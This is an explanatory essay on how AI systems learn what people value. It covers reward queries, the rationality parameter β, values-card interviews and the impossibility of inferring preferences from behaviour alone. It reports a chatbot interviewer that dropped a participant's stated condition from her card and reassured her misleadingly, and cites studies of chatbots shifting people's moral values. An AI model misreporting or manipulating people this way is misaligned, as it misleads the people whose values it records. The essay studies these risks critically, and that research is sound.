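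The short lists of candidates also rely on Alice judging each reward function by its behaviour, but she might look at the weights instead. Suppose the $7 flight has sold out and the learner offers two new candidates. One has a penalty of $5 per stop and none for flying overnight, which leads to buying the $6 flight. The other has a penalty of $3 for flying overnight and none for stops, which leads to buying the $8 flight. Alice prefers the $8 flight, but she minds stops more than overnight travel, so the weights of the first candidate may look more like her own. If she picks it for that reason, the learner will wrongly conclude that she prefers the $6 flight and lower the probability of the $3 penalty to 0.23.

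Mindermann and colleagues expect designers to look at the behaviour, but they give three reasons for asking about reward functions instead of simply showing people two behaviours. There are usually far fewer reward functions than behaviours to search through, so good questions are easier to find. Each behaviour shown is also the best one under some reward function, which makes it easier to understand than a random one. Finally, a single slider can cover many candidate reward functions at once.

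### Simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on two tasks. In one, the system chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The system usually started with a million possible true reward functions, all equally likely, and asked 20 questions. The researchers then measured how far its behaviour fell short of the best possible in 100 new environments.

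Active inverse reward design did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design and often recovered the true reward function. In a smaller test with 10,000 possible reward functions, even randomly chosen short lists overtook ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better on the first question because they identified the best behaviour sooner, but they gave the learner little information after that.

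The method also worked when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the candidates gave each feature a separate weight. It failed when the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward had this simpler form. The learner then became confident about the reward function, and the machine behaved badly in new environments.

A computer program gave all the answers. It chose among the candidates using the same formula, with the same β of 0.5, that the learner used to interpret the choices, so the learner's assumptions about the designer were exactly right. The simulated designer never judged a candidate by its weights and made only random errors. Like the tests by Reddy and colleagues, these tests do not show that a person could answer the questions. The researchers acknowledged that they had unrealistically assumed people would answer long lists as accurately as short ones, and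 they hoped to test real designers later.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method to several environments. The designer answers the same question separately in each one, and the machine plans cautiously while the learner is still uncertain. In tests on a 12 × 12 grid, the original method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward function. With several environments, the learner identified it after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when new features kept appearing. Liampas chose questions in a faster but less effective way than the best available, so the original method might have done better with more computing power.

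He also tried asking for one answer for a whole group of environments, but then the learner never settled on a reward function. A single answer is ambiguous because a candidate can be the best in one environment and the worst in another.

Liampas simulated the answers as well, using a program that had access to the true reward function. He notes that a real person doesn't know that function, and that judging a candidate by its weights alone is very difficult. He suggests showing people what the machine would do under each candidate and highlighting where the behaviours differ.

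### Designing for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ran a related study with human participants in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants wrote a separate reward function for each environment, and the researchers then combined the functions using inverse reward design.

Suppose one list offers Alice a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, and another offers a $6 overnight flight and a $10 daytime flight. Her true penalty for flying overnight is $3, so she wants the daytime flight from the first list and the overnight flight from the second. If she writes one reward function for both lists, its penalty must be between $2 and $4. If she writes a separate function for each list, she can use any penalty above $2 for the first and any below $4 for the second, such as $8 and $0. The learner works out which flight each function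 would lead to and infers that her true penalty is probably between $2 and $4.

In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for a machine moving through five grid environments. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, writing a separate reward function for each environment and a single one for all of them.

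Over the two experiments, writing separate functions took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single one, and the resulting rewards led to 69.8 per cent less regret when machines used them in new environments. Ratings for ease of use were 84.6 per cent higher. To test whether the improvement came only from treating the functions as evidence, Ratner and colleagues applied inverse reward design to the single functions too. This helped, but separate functions still led to significantly less regret.

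Ratner and colleagues then varied the task in three more experiments, each with 80 people. On average, designing separate functions still took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, both methods were easy, and with all five, the designer had to consider everything at once under either method. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

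In easier environments, where many reward functions would produce the right behaviour, people found one more quickly, but it revealed less about the true reward function. Machines had less regret in new environments when they used results from harder environments, where only a few reward functions would work.

The researchers showed these participants the desired behaviour and asked them to find weights that would reproduce it, so the participants did not have to know what they wanted. The researchers wanted everyone to interpret the task the same way, but recognised that a real designer would have to come up with the behaviour. The study is good evidence that people can find weights for a behaviour they can see, but it doesn't show whether they could say which behaviour they prefer, or would give the same answer twice.

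### Practitioners choosing and tuning rewards

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward) to choose between reward functions for a small simulated task. The practitioners tried to match the preferences of an expert in the task.

Reward values that look sensible can have surprising consequences. In an example from the same paper, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Despite the large penalty, a car with a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked.

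The researchers gave the practitioners a score that measures how well each reward function agrees with the expert's preferences. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs of behaviours that the function and the expert rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. A function that agrees with the expert on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When practitioners could see the score, they were 41 per cent more successful at choosing reward functions that trained machines to perform well, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it.

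In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, a task close to a large feature query. The five who worked without the score adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and machines trained on their final functions landed on the target in 20 per cent of attempts. The six who saw the score averaged 44 adjustments, and their machines succeeded in 63 per cent. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the groups were so small, but the low success rate without the score suggests that even specialists struggle to judge weights by looking at them.

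The practitioners were not describing their own reward functions in either study. In the lunar lander task, one of the researchers played the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Each practitioner watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert preferred. *CRED* (2026) describes another user study, in which people compared robots' movements. The instructions in that study also defined the true reward function, so that the researchers could check what the learner inferred.

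### When β is wrong

The learner must assume a value of β to interpret an answer. The table shows how the assumed value affects the probability of the $3 penalty after Alice chooses between the candidates that buy the $8 and $6 flights.

| Assumed β | She chooses the $8 flight | She chooses the $6 flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 5 | more than 0.99 | 0.007 |

Suppose the penalty really is $3 and Alice picks the $6 flight by mistake. At β = 5, the learner almost rules out the true penalty. At β = 0.1, its probabilities hardly change, but it also learns very little when she answers correctly. She would have to choose the $8 flight 12 times in a row to raise the probability of the $3 penalty to 0.86, which one answer achieves at β = 1.

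A value that is too low therefore wastes questions. For values that are too high, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that the harm from a mistake grows exponentially. If a mistake costs the person an amount c, the learner assigns a probability of at most exp(−βc) to someone with the true reward function making it. For a mistake that costs $1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. The paper recommends guessing low when there is no good estimate.

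The assumed β also affects which questions the learner asks. A learner that assumes β = 5 would expect the question about the $6 and $8 flights to provide 0.97 bits of information, but someone whose true β is 1 would provide only 0.30. If the learner can choose between different kinds of question, it may keep asking the kind that people answer badly. In simulations, comparisons of two behaviours gave the learner more information than demonstrations when people made many errors, and less when they made few.

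The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases and estimated β from their answers. One simulated person gave too much weight to immediate rewards and to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, a learner that assumed β = 1 scored 0.37. Estimating β improved this to 0.11, and a learner with an exact model of both biases scored 0.05. But estimating β made little difference for simulated people who were too optimistic about their chances of a good outcome. In some cases, every reward function fitted their behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the right one with any value of β.

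The same researchers then tested seven people. Each square of a grid had one of four colours, and the screen showed how many points each colour was worth. For each of five reward functions, participants gave five demonstrations by steering a marker across the grid, and compared five pairs of routes. The researchers deliberately made steering difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if participants didn't press a key. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

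The researchers estimated β for each reward function from each person's answers about the other four. With demonstrations, the learner inferred rewards significantly better using these estimates than with β fixed at 1 (p = 0.02). The improvement was even clearer when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001), because it could avoid the kind of feedback that people found difficult. With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), since people answered almost perfectly and the value of β mattered less.

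The sample was small, but the results support estimating β separately for each kind of question. They are less informative about reward queries, because the participants could read the reward function off the screen. Their errors came from steering badly or misjudging a route. Alice could make those errors too, but she could also be unsure how much she minds flying overnight, and the estimated β would not include that uncertainty. To measure it in the same way, the researchers would need to know her reward function beforehand. They acknowledge that their approach assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head.

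## Asking people to confirm a written statement of what they value

Few people outside engineering would want to express their values by moving sliders. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can ask about those values in ordinary words. A model can interview someone, write down what they seem to want, and ask them to confirm or correct it. The interview provides evidence in the person's own words, but a confirmation shows only that they agreed to the model's wording.

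### Interviews without a confirmation

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested interviews alone. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, the model asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about cases it had invented. Other participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing news stories. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 in each group.

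Everyone then judged a set of new examples, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from the interview, paragraph or labels. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. On a measure that rewarded both accuracy and speed, interviews beat paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to confirm this for the stolen bread. People found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

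The paragraphs had gaps that their writers hadn't noticed. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People who described their taste in articles rated how well their own paragraph covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then at 3.9 after seeing the new examples. For the stolen bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. These people had preferences that they could apply to a case but could not list in advance.

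Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people wanted. For each new example, they compared the share of people who said yes among those who had been interviewed and those who had written paragraphs, and saw no effect. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But if an interview made some people stricter about theft and others more lenient, the average could stay the same. The model also only asked questions and never presented a conclusion for people to approve.

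### From an interview to a values card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) added a written statement of what each participant values, which the participant is asked to confirm. Their method, moral graph elicitation, collects values from many people to guide how a language model behaves. They tried it on 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

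The researchers define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding those that are merely useful. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quietness counts as a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

The interview has four steps.

1. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the question.
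2. GPT-4 asks follow-up questions. It may ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, what good thing a rule protects, when they lived by this value, or whom they admire for it.
3. It writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.
4. The participant confirms the card or asks for changes until satisfied.

The list is supposed to make a card more specific than a word such as "honesty". Two people who value honesty would get different cards if one watches for claims that go beyond the evidence and the other watches for ways a listener could misunderstand what they say.

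Ninety-seven per cent of participants reached a card, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". But the card did not always come from their own interview. Before showing someone a new card, the software looked for a similar one among those already collected. If GPT-4 judged that both expressed the same value, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it represented them. When the researchers later checked these merged cards with participants, 95 per cent felt well represented.

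### Which value is wiser

To combine the cards, the researchers asked participants to compare values. They define value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B with something else that matters.

Most people would find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. In one story, the narrator used to rely on discipline. After a conversation about astronomy, they spend hours reading about it and decide that curiosity is the better motive. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser (yes, no or not sure). If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's and labelled it with the context, such as "when motivation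 is an issue". The result was a moral graph with 85 cards and 100 arrows.

They ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A card scores higher when arrows lead to it, and higher still when those arrows come from high-scoring cards. Suppose ten people say that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and ten others say that understanding the child is wiser than curiosity. Counting votes would give curiosity and understanding ten each. With PageRank's usual settings, discipline scores 0.18, curiosity 0.34 and understanding 0.47. Understanding scores highest because the votes for curiosity over discipline also raise its score, even though nobody compared understanding with discipline. This method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs more research.

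They also acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been approving of the story. An earlier report on the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, counts 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. The researchers dropped only two of these because participants disagreed about the direction. This strong agreement would be more convincing if other participants had read and rejected equally persuasive stories about people who gave up curiosity for discipline.

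The graph is still not a reward function, because it assigns no numbers to a chatbot's possible replies. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest having people or a language model score each reply by how well it follows the winning card, but leave the training for later work. The scores would depend on how the raters interpreted the card.

### What a yes proves

Of the 500 participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw where their card had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89 per cent thought the position was fair. The Meaning Alignment Institute cautions that participants judged only the process, since none had used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

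How much a learner should infer from a yes depends on how often people also confirm a card that is wrong for them. Suppose a card has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and people confirm a right card 95 per cent of the time. If they confirm a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, a yes raises the probability that the card is right to 0.83. If they confirm a wrong one 85 per cent of the time, a yes raises it only to 0.53. Asking provides 0.48 bits of information on average in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

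A high approval rate doesn't show that the statements are accurate. People could approve a vague statement as easily as an accurate one, because it gives them little to object to. If a model revises a statement until the person is satisfied, the result may be accurate, or it may only be too general to reject.

In the same study, participants saw six cards, some written for the question they had picked and some for the other two, and chose the ones they thought it would be wise to apply to their question. They chose 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but the same figures could mean that the cards contain little that is specific to any situation. Participants turned down more than 60 per cent of the cards, so they were not accepting everything. The software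 had also picked cards that resembled each person's own, which would make the two groups of cards more alike.

A published transcript shows that a yes alone can leave out important conditions. A participant first wrote that abortion would be murder. Later in the interview, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college, when she would have had an abortion, and said her faith had matured since then. GPT-4 wrote a card for her, titled "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT was to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She replied "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because in her view encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

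The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and it thanked her for submitting her value. The card in the transcript does not include that condition. If a Muslim user asked for advice, following the card would produce what she had objected to. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the researchers were collecting cards for a graph that could guide one model for everybody.

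Her objection depended on whether she was answering for herself or for others. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a survey that asked about each separately. In it, 51 people compared two computer-generated constitutions (lists of principles for an AI system) and said which they would prefer personally and which they would prefer for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Another 50 people judged single principles in the same two ways.

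### One card, two dispatchers

Even a sincere yes, with no conditions attached, can leave the most important question open. Suppose a food-rescue charity interviews two dispatchers, Rosa and Ben, and the model writes the same card for both:

**Food where it matters.** Get good food to the people who need it.
- PANTRIES that have gone a long time without a delivery
- FOOD that could spoil before anyone eats it

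Both say that the card describes them perfectly. Then a load of salad arrives. The nearby pantry had a delivery yesterday, but all the salad would get there fresh. The distant pantry has had nothing for six weeks, but half the salad would spoil on the way. On scales from 0 to 10, the nearby pantry scores 2 for need and 10 for food saved, and the distant one scores 9 for need and 5 for food saved. Rosa gives need a weight of 3 and food saved a weight of 1. Ben's weights are reversed.

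| | Nearby pantry | Distant pantry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 | 3 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 32 | Distant |
| Ben | 1 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 | 1 × 9 + 3 × 5 = 24 | Nearby |

When they say yes, the learner can infer that both weights are positive. But the decision depends on the ratio between them. The distant pantry is better whenever the weight on need is more than 5/7 of the weight on food saved, and nothing on the card indicates whether a person's weight on need is that high.

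Merging similar cards would hide the disagreement completely. Klingefjord and colleagues merge two cards when people following either one would pay attention to the same things and the person who wrote each card would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. Rosa's and Ben's cards meet both conditions, so the graph would record Rosa and Ben as sharing a value.

Klingefjord and colleagues do address conflicts between values. A wiser card can set out how to balance two concerns, and the arrows show the context in which it applies. The charity could add a card for food that is about to spoil, and Rosa and Ben would probably disagree about it. But someone first has to notice that the original card is ambiguous. Asking each dispatcher what they would do with the salad would reveal the ambiguity immediately.

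### Ratings and trade-offs

Asking people to rate a statement gives more information than asking them to say yes to it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest recent test with real people in *CoVal*, published by OpenAI. They showed about 1,000 people from 19 countries up to 20 questions on which values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, participants ranked four chatbot replies. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own.

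The researchers score a new reply by adding up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and dividing by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An average rating of 5 from 16 people therefore contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a rating of 10 from one person.

They tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. These people ranked new sets of three replies to 140 of the questions. When two replies had different scores, the person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75 per cent of pairs. A shortened version, with at most four compatible criteria per question, did about as well.

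This is better evidence than satisfaction with a card, because the ratings had to predict choices that people had not yet made. However, Hitzig and colleagues pooled the ratings, so the test does not show that one person's ratings predict that person's choices. Some criteria also conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal, average ratings were positive both for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and for including relevant Islamic context. The two averages may come from different people, because when someone added a criterion, only that person rated it. But even one person could approve of both, because rating criteria separately does not require choosing between them.

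*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a study that recruited 1,789 US adults and had them choose between five values, including safety and honesty, two at a time in short scenarios. Every possible pair appeared twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. After exclusions, 1,649 people remained, and on average they made the same choice both times for 79 per cent of pairs. They took nine seconds longer over the pairs where their choice changed, and the researchers interpret these changes as near-indifference more than carelessness. If a person only said yes to a values card, their answer would not show which of its concerns they were nearly indifferent between.

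*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one way to get the weights for a reward function from a written document. A language model scores possible replies on 89 criteria and ranks the replies by how well they follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The researchers then fit weights that reproduce the rankings. The weights therefore reflect the model's interpretation of the constitution, and someone who had approved every sentence of the text could still disagree with the weights.

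People can also judge the behaviour that a statement leads to. In the user study of *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants watched videos of machines trained on reward functions that language models had written, and rated how well the behaviour matched written instructions. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people watched a robot arm and typed corrections, and by the end the robot had learned the intended reward. The researchers had chosen preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics in advance, so the experiment shows that people can explain a preference in words when they already know what it is.

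### Discovery or suggestion

Supporters of these interviews reply that people need help to say what they value. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people asked about their values usually talk about goals, rules or slogans, and that the right questions help them get past these. They also argue that people can't easily make up a value, because only someone who has lived by it knows what to pay attention to. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's report, 71 per cent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. Li and colleagues also found that the model's questions raised points people hadn't considered, especially about email addresses and stolen bread.

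The lowered ratings for the paragraphs support this reply, since those people had left things out. But a person who accepts a suggestion may also feel that their thinking has become clearer. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month and then saw a language model's account of their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the model's predictions of their answers to a 57-item questionnaire matched their actual answers only moderately. It consistently overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

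Talking to a chatbot can also change people's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that short conversations with any of three commercial models shifted the values people reported towards openness to change and self-enhancement, though the shift had faded by the next task. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice influenced people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting changes in an experiment with 53 people in which the chatbot had instructions to push moral ratings up or down. The last two studies used deliberate advice or persuasion, which a careful interviewer would avoid, so they show that the risk exists but not how large it is in an ordinary interview.

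Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, a description of the values-card software, claims that the interviewer double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds". Asking the person again cannot show whether a value came from the interviewer, because someone who has sincerely adopted a suggested value will confirm it again.

An experiment could separate discovery from suggestion if it recorded people's choices before the interview. Dispatchers such as Rosa and Ben would first decide where to send 40 loads of food and write a paragraph about their priorities. Each would then talk to one of two interviewers, assigned at random. One would ask more about need and the other more about waste. Some dispatchers would then see a card with their priorities reversed. This method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer. All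 the dispatchers would decide about new loads that day and again a month later.

| Measurement | If the interview discovers a value | If the interview suggests one |
|---|---|---|
| Cards from the two interviewers | Similar for people who had chosen alike | Different, in line with the questions |
| Reversed cards | Most people correct them | Many people confirm them |
| Choices before the interview | The card predicts them better than the paragraph does | The card predicts them no better |
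| Choices a month later | The card still predicts them | The card may or may not predict them |

The last row is the weakest test because the effect of a suggestion can last. The third can fail when someone has learned from the interview. If Ben had never thought about pantries that go weeks without food, and the interview made him care about them, his card wouldn't predict his earlier choices. To check for this, the researchers could also give everyone the other interviewer's questions. If the dispatchers had been learning, those who had originally chosen alike should end up with similar priorities whichever interviewer came first. If the first interviewer's questions still determined the result, the card would reflect the interview more than the dispatcher.

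## What answers reveal when the person's rationality is unknown

Even when an interviewer doesn't suggest an answer, the learner has to decide what the answer is evidence of. Suppose Rosa says yes to a card that puts need before waste. She may agree with it, but people also say yes to end a conversation, and a few enjoy saying the opposite of what they think. To infer her reward function from her answer, the learner has to know how what she says depends on what she wants.

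Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for what turns a person's reward function into a policy. A policy here means what the person would do or say in every situation. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and habitual mistakes, while the reward function represents what they want. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if it produces that policy.

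The learner sees Rosa's policy and has to infer both her reward function and how rationally she pursues it. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what one of them is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the learner can't work out her reward function even if it already knows her whole policy and can therefore predict her answer to any question.

### Every reward function fits

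Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to define, for any policy, a planner that returns it whatever the reward function is. They call this the indifferent planner. Someone whose indifferent planner returned Rosa's policy would behave exactly as she does even if they loved waste and hated feeding people, so her behaviour can't rule that reward function out. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a learner can't conclude anything without making assumptions.

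Asking about more situations resolves some other ambiguities. For example, Reddy and colleagues' two train conductors give different answers once someone describes the right dilemma. Asking about more situations would not help with Rosa, because the learner already knows what she would do in every dilemma.

This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose a machine must choose between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. If it always picks the first, it may get 2 less than the better action would give. If it tosses a coin, it may still get 1 less on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: when every reward function is possible, no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the largest possible regret.

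### Four readings of the same answers

Answering a question is behaviour too, so the theorem covers reward queries. Suppose the learner asks Rosa, "Does need matter more to you than waste?" and she says yes. If she is sincere, need matters more to her. If she always says the opposite of the truth, waste matters more. If she says yes to whatever people ask, her answer doesn't reveal which matters more.

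The learner can check whether Rosa says yes to everything by asking the reverse question, whether waste matters more to her than need. She says no, which rules that out. But she may be reciting the charity's official policy, which puts need first, regardless of her own view.

| If Rosa is | Her reward function | "Does need matter more?" | "Does waste matter more?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Need matters more | Yes | No |
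| Contrary | Waste matters more | Yes | No |
| Agreeable | Could be either | Yes | Yes |
| Reciting the policy | Could be either | Yes | No |

A question that the policy doesn't cover might catch someone who is reciting it. But a perfectly contrary person gives the same answers as a sincere person with the opposite reward function, including "yes" to "Are you being sincere?", so no question can distinguish the two.

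Suppose the learner starts with a 90 per cent probability that Rosa is sincere and a 10 per cent probability that she is contrary, and treats it as equally likely that she cares more about need or about waste. After her first yes, the probability that she cares more about need is 90 per cent. After a hundred more answers, all consistent with the first, it is unchanged, because the learner's confidence comes entirely from what it assumed about her sincerity.

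The noisily rational model rules out the contrary reading by assuming β is positive. Reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so fitting β to her answers can't determine its sign.

Watching Rosa's deliveries would not settle the matter either. If she sends the salad to the distant pantry, the contrary reading still fits, provided she acts against her own wishes as well as speaking against them. The learner has observed nothing that counts against this, though nobody would believe it of a real dispatcher.

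### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule would exclude tricks like the indifferent planner. They measured the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

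| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does the one thing she doesn't want to do |

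The argument has four steps.

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with Rosa's behaviour, whatever it is.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy. The instruction to do this is short, so a program for the policy need be hardly longer than a program for the pair.
3. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with another short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever this policy does".
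4. Each pair in the table is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

A learner that prefers simple explanations might halve a pair's starting probability for every extra bit in its program. If Rosa's true pair took 20 bits more than the greedy one, the learner would consider it about a million times less likely. It would then conclude that she values saying yes when someone shows her the card, and it would learn nothing from her answer about where she wants the food to go.

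The opposite interpretation also remains possible. A program only has to reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back to turn the true pair of planner and reward function into its opposite. The two pairs are therefore about equally complex, however complicated the true one is.

The claim that the true pair is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program for the true pair would need a lot of such detail, which the absurd pairs avoid because they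 never separate mistakes from wishes.

Both results also depend on the programming language. A language could use the symbol "0" for the true pair, but its designer would already have to know that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take short programs. They also found that counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

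The sincere and contrary readings make identical predictions about Rosa, but a machine built to give her what she wants would do opposite things depending on which one it accepted. The ambiguity therefore matters more here than in physics, where someone could also propose a law of nature that simply lists every event. A physicist who wants predictions needn't worry about such a law, because every description that fits gives the same ones.

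### An assumption from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to supply an assumption about the planner or the reward function that observations can't provide. They call this a normative assumption and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that what is the case never implies what ought to be. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post on the same framework, discusses the assumption that stated regret is accurate. Under this assumption, a learner treats a purchase the buyer regrets as a mistake rather than evidence of what they wanted. The post also raises the question of why a learner should trust only statements of regret. For reward queries, the corresponding assumption might be that people answer sincerely when a question is clear and they have nothing to gain by lying.

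People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this agreement as evidence for their view rather than an objection to it. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

Ordinary knowledge can therefore supply the assumption, but a designer still has to decide to use it. A language model trained on human writing could learn to predict how people usually interpret a yes, but its designer would have to add the premise that those interpretations are correct.

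Ordinary knowledge is good enough to rule out a dispatcher who secretly loves waste, but it is much less reliable about subtler mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about gambles like the ones Hines and Larson describe, where common choices conflict with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research that found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. So if the learner asked Rosa which of her answers were mistakes, it would have to interpret that answer too.

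The thinking that produces the answers is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house. Her opponent can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he is betting confidently, and she stays in the hand. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confidence that he has the cards he needs.

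The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her choice. It would be easy to tell them apart if her thinking were a readable program with labelled parts. One program would estimate her chances from the cards and stay in when they were above 50 per cent, while the other would estimate them from his manner and stay in when they were below 50 per cent. The parts of a human brain are not labelled, so anyone reading hers this way would first have to know which part represents the cards.

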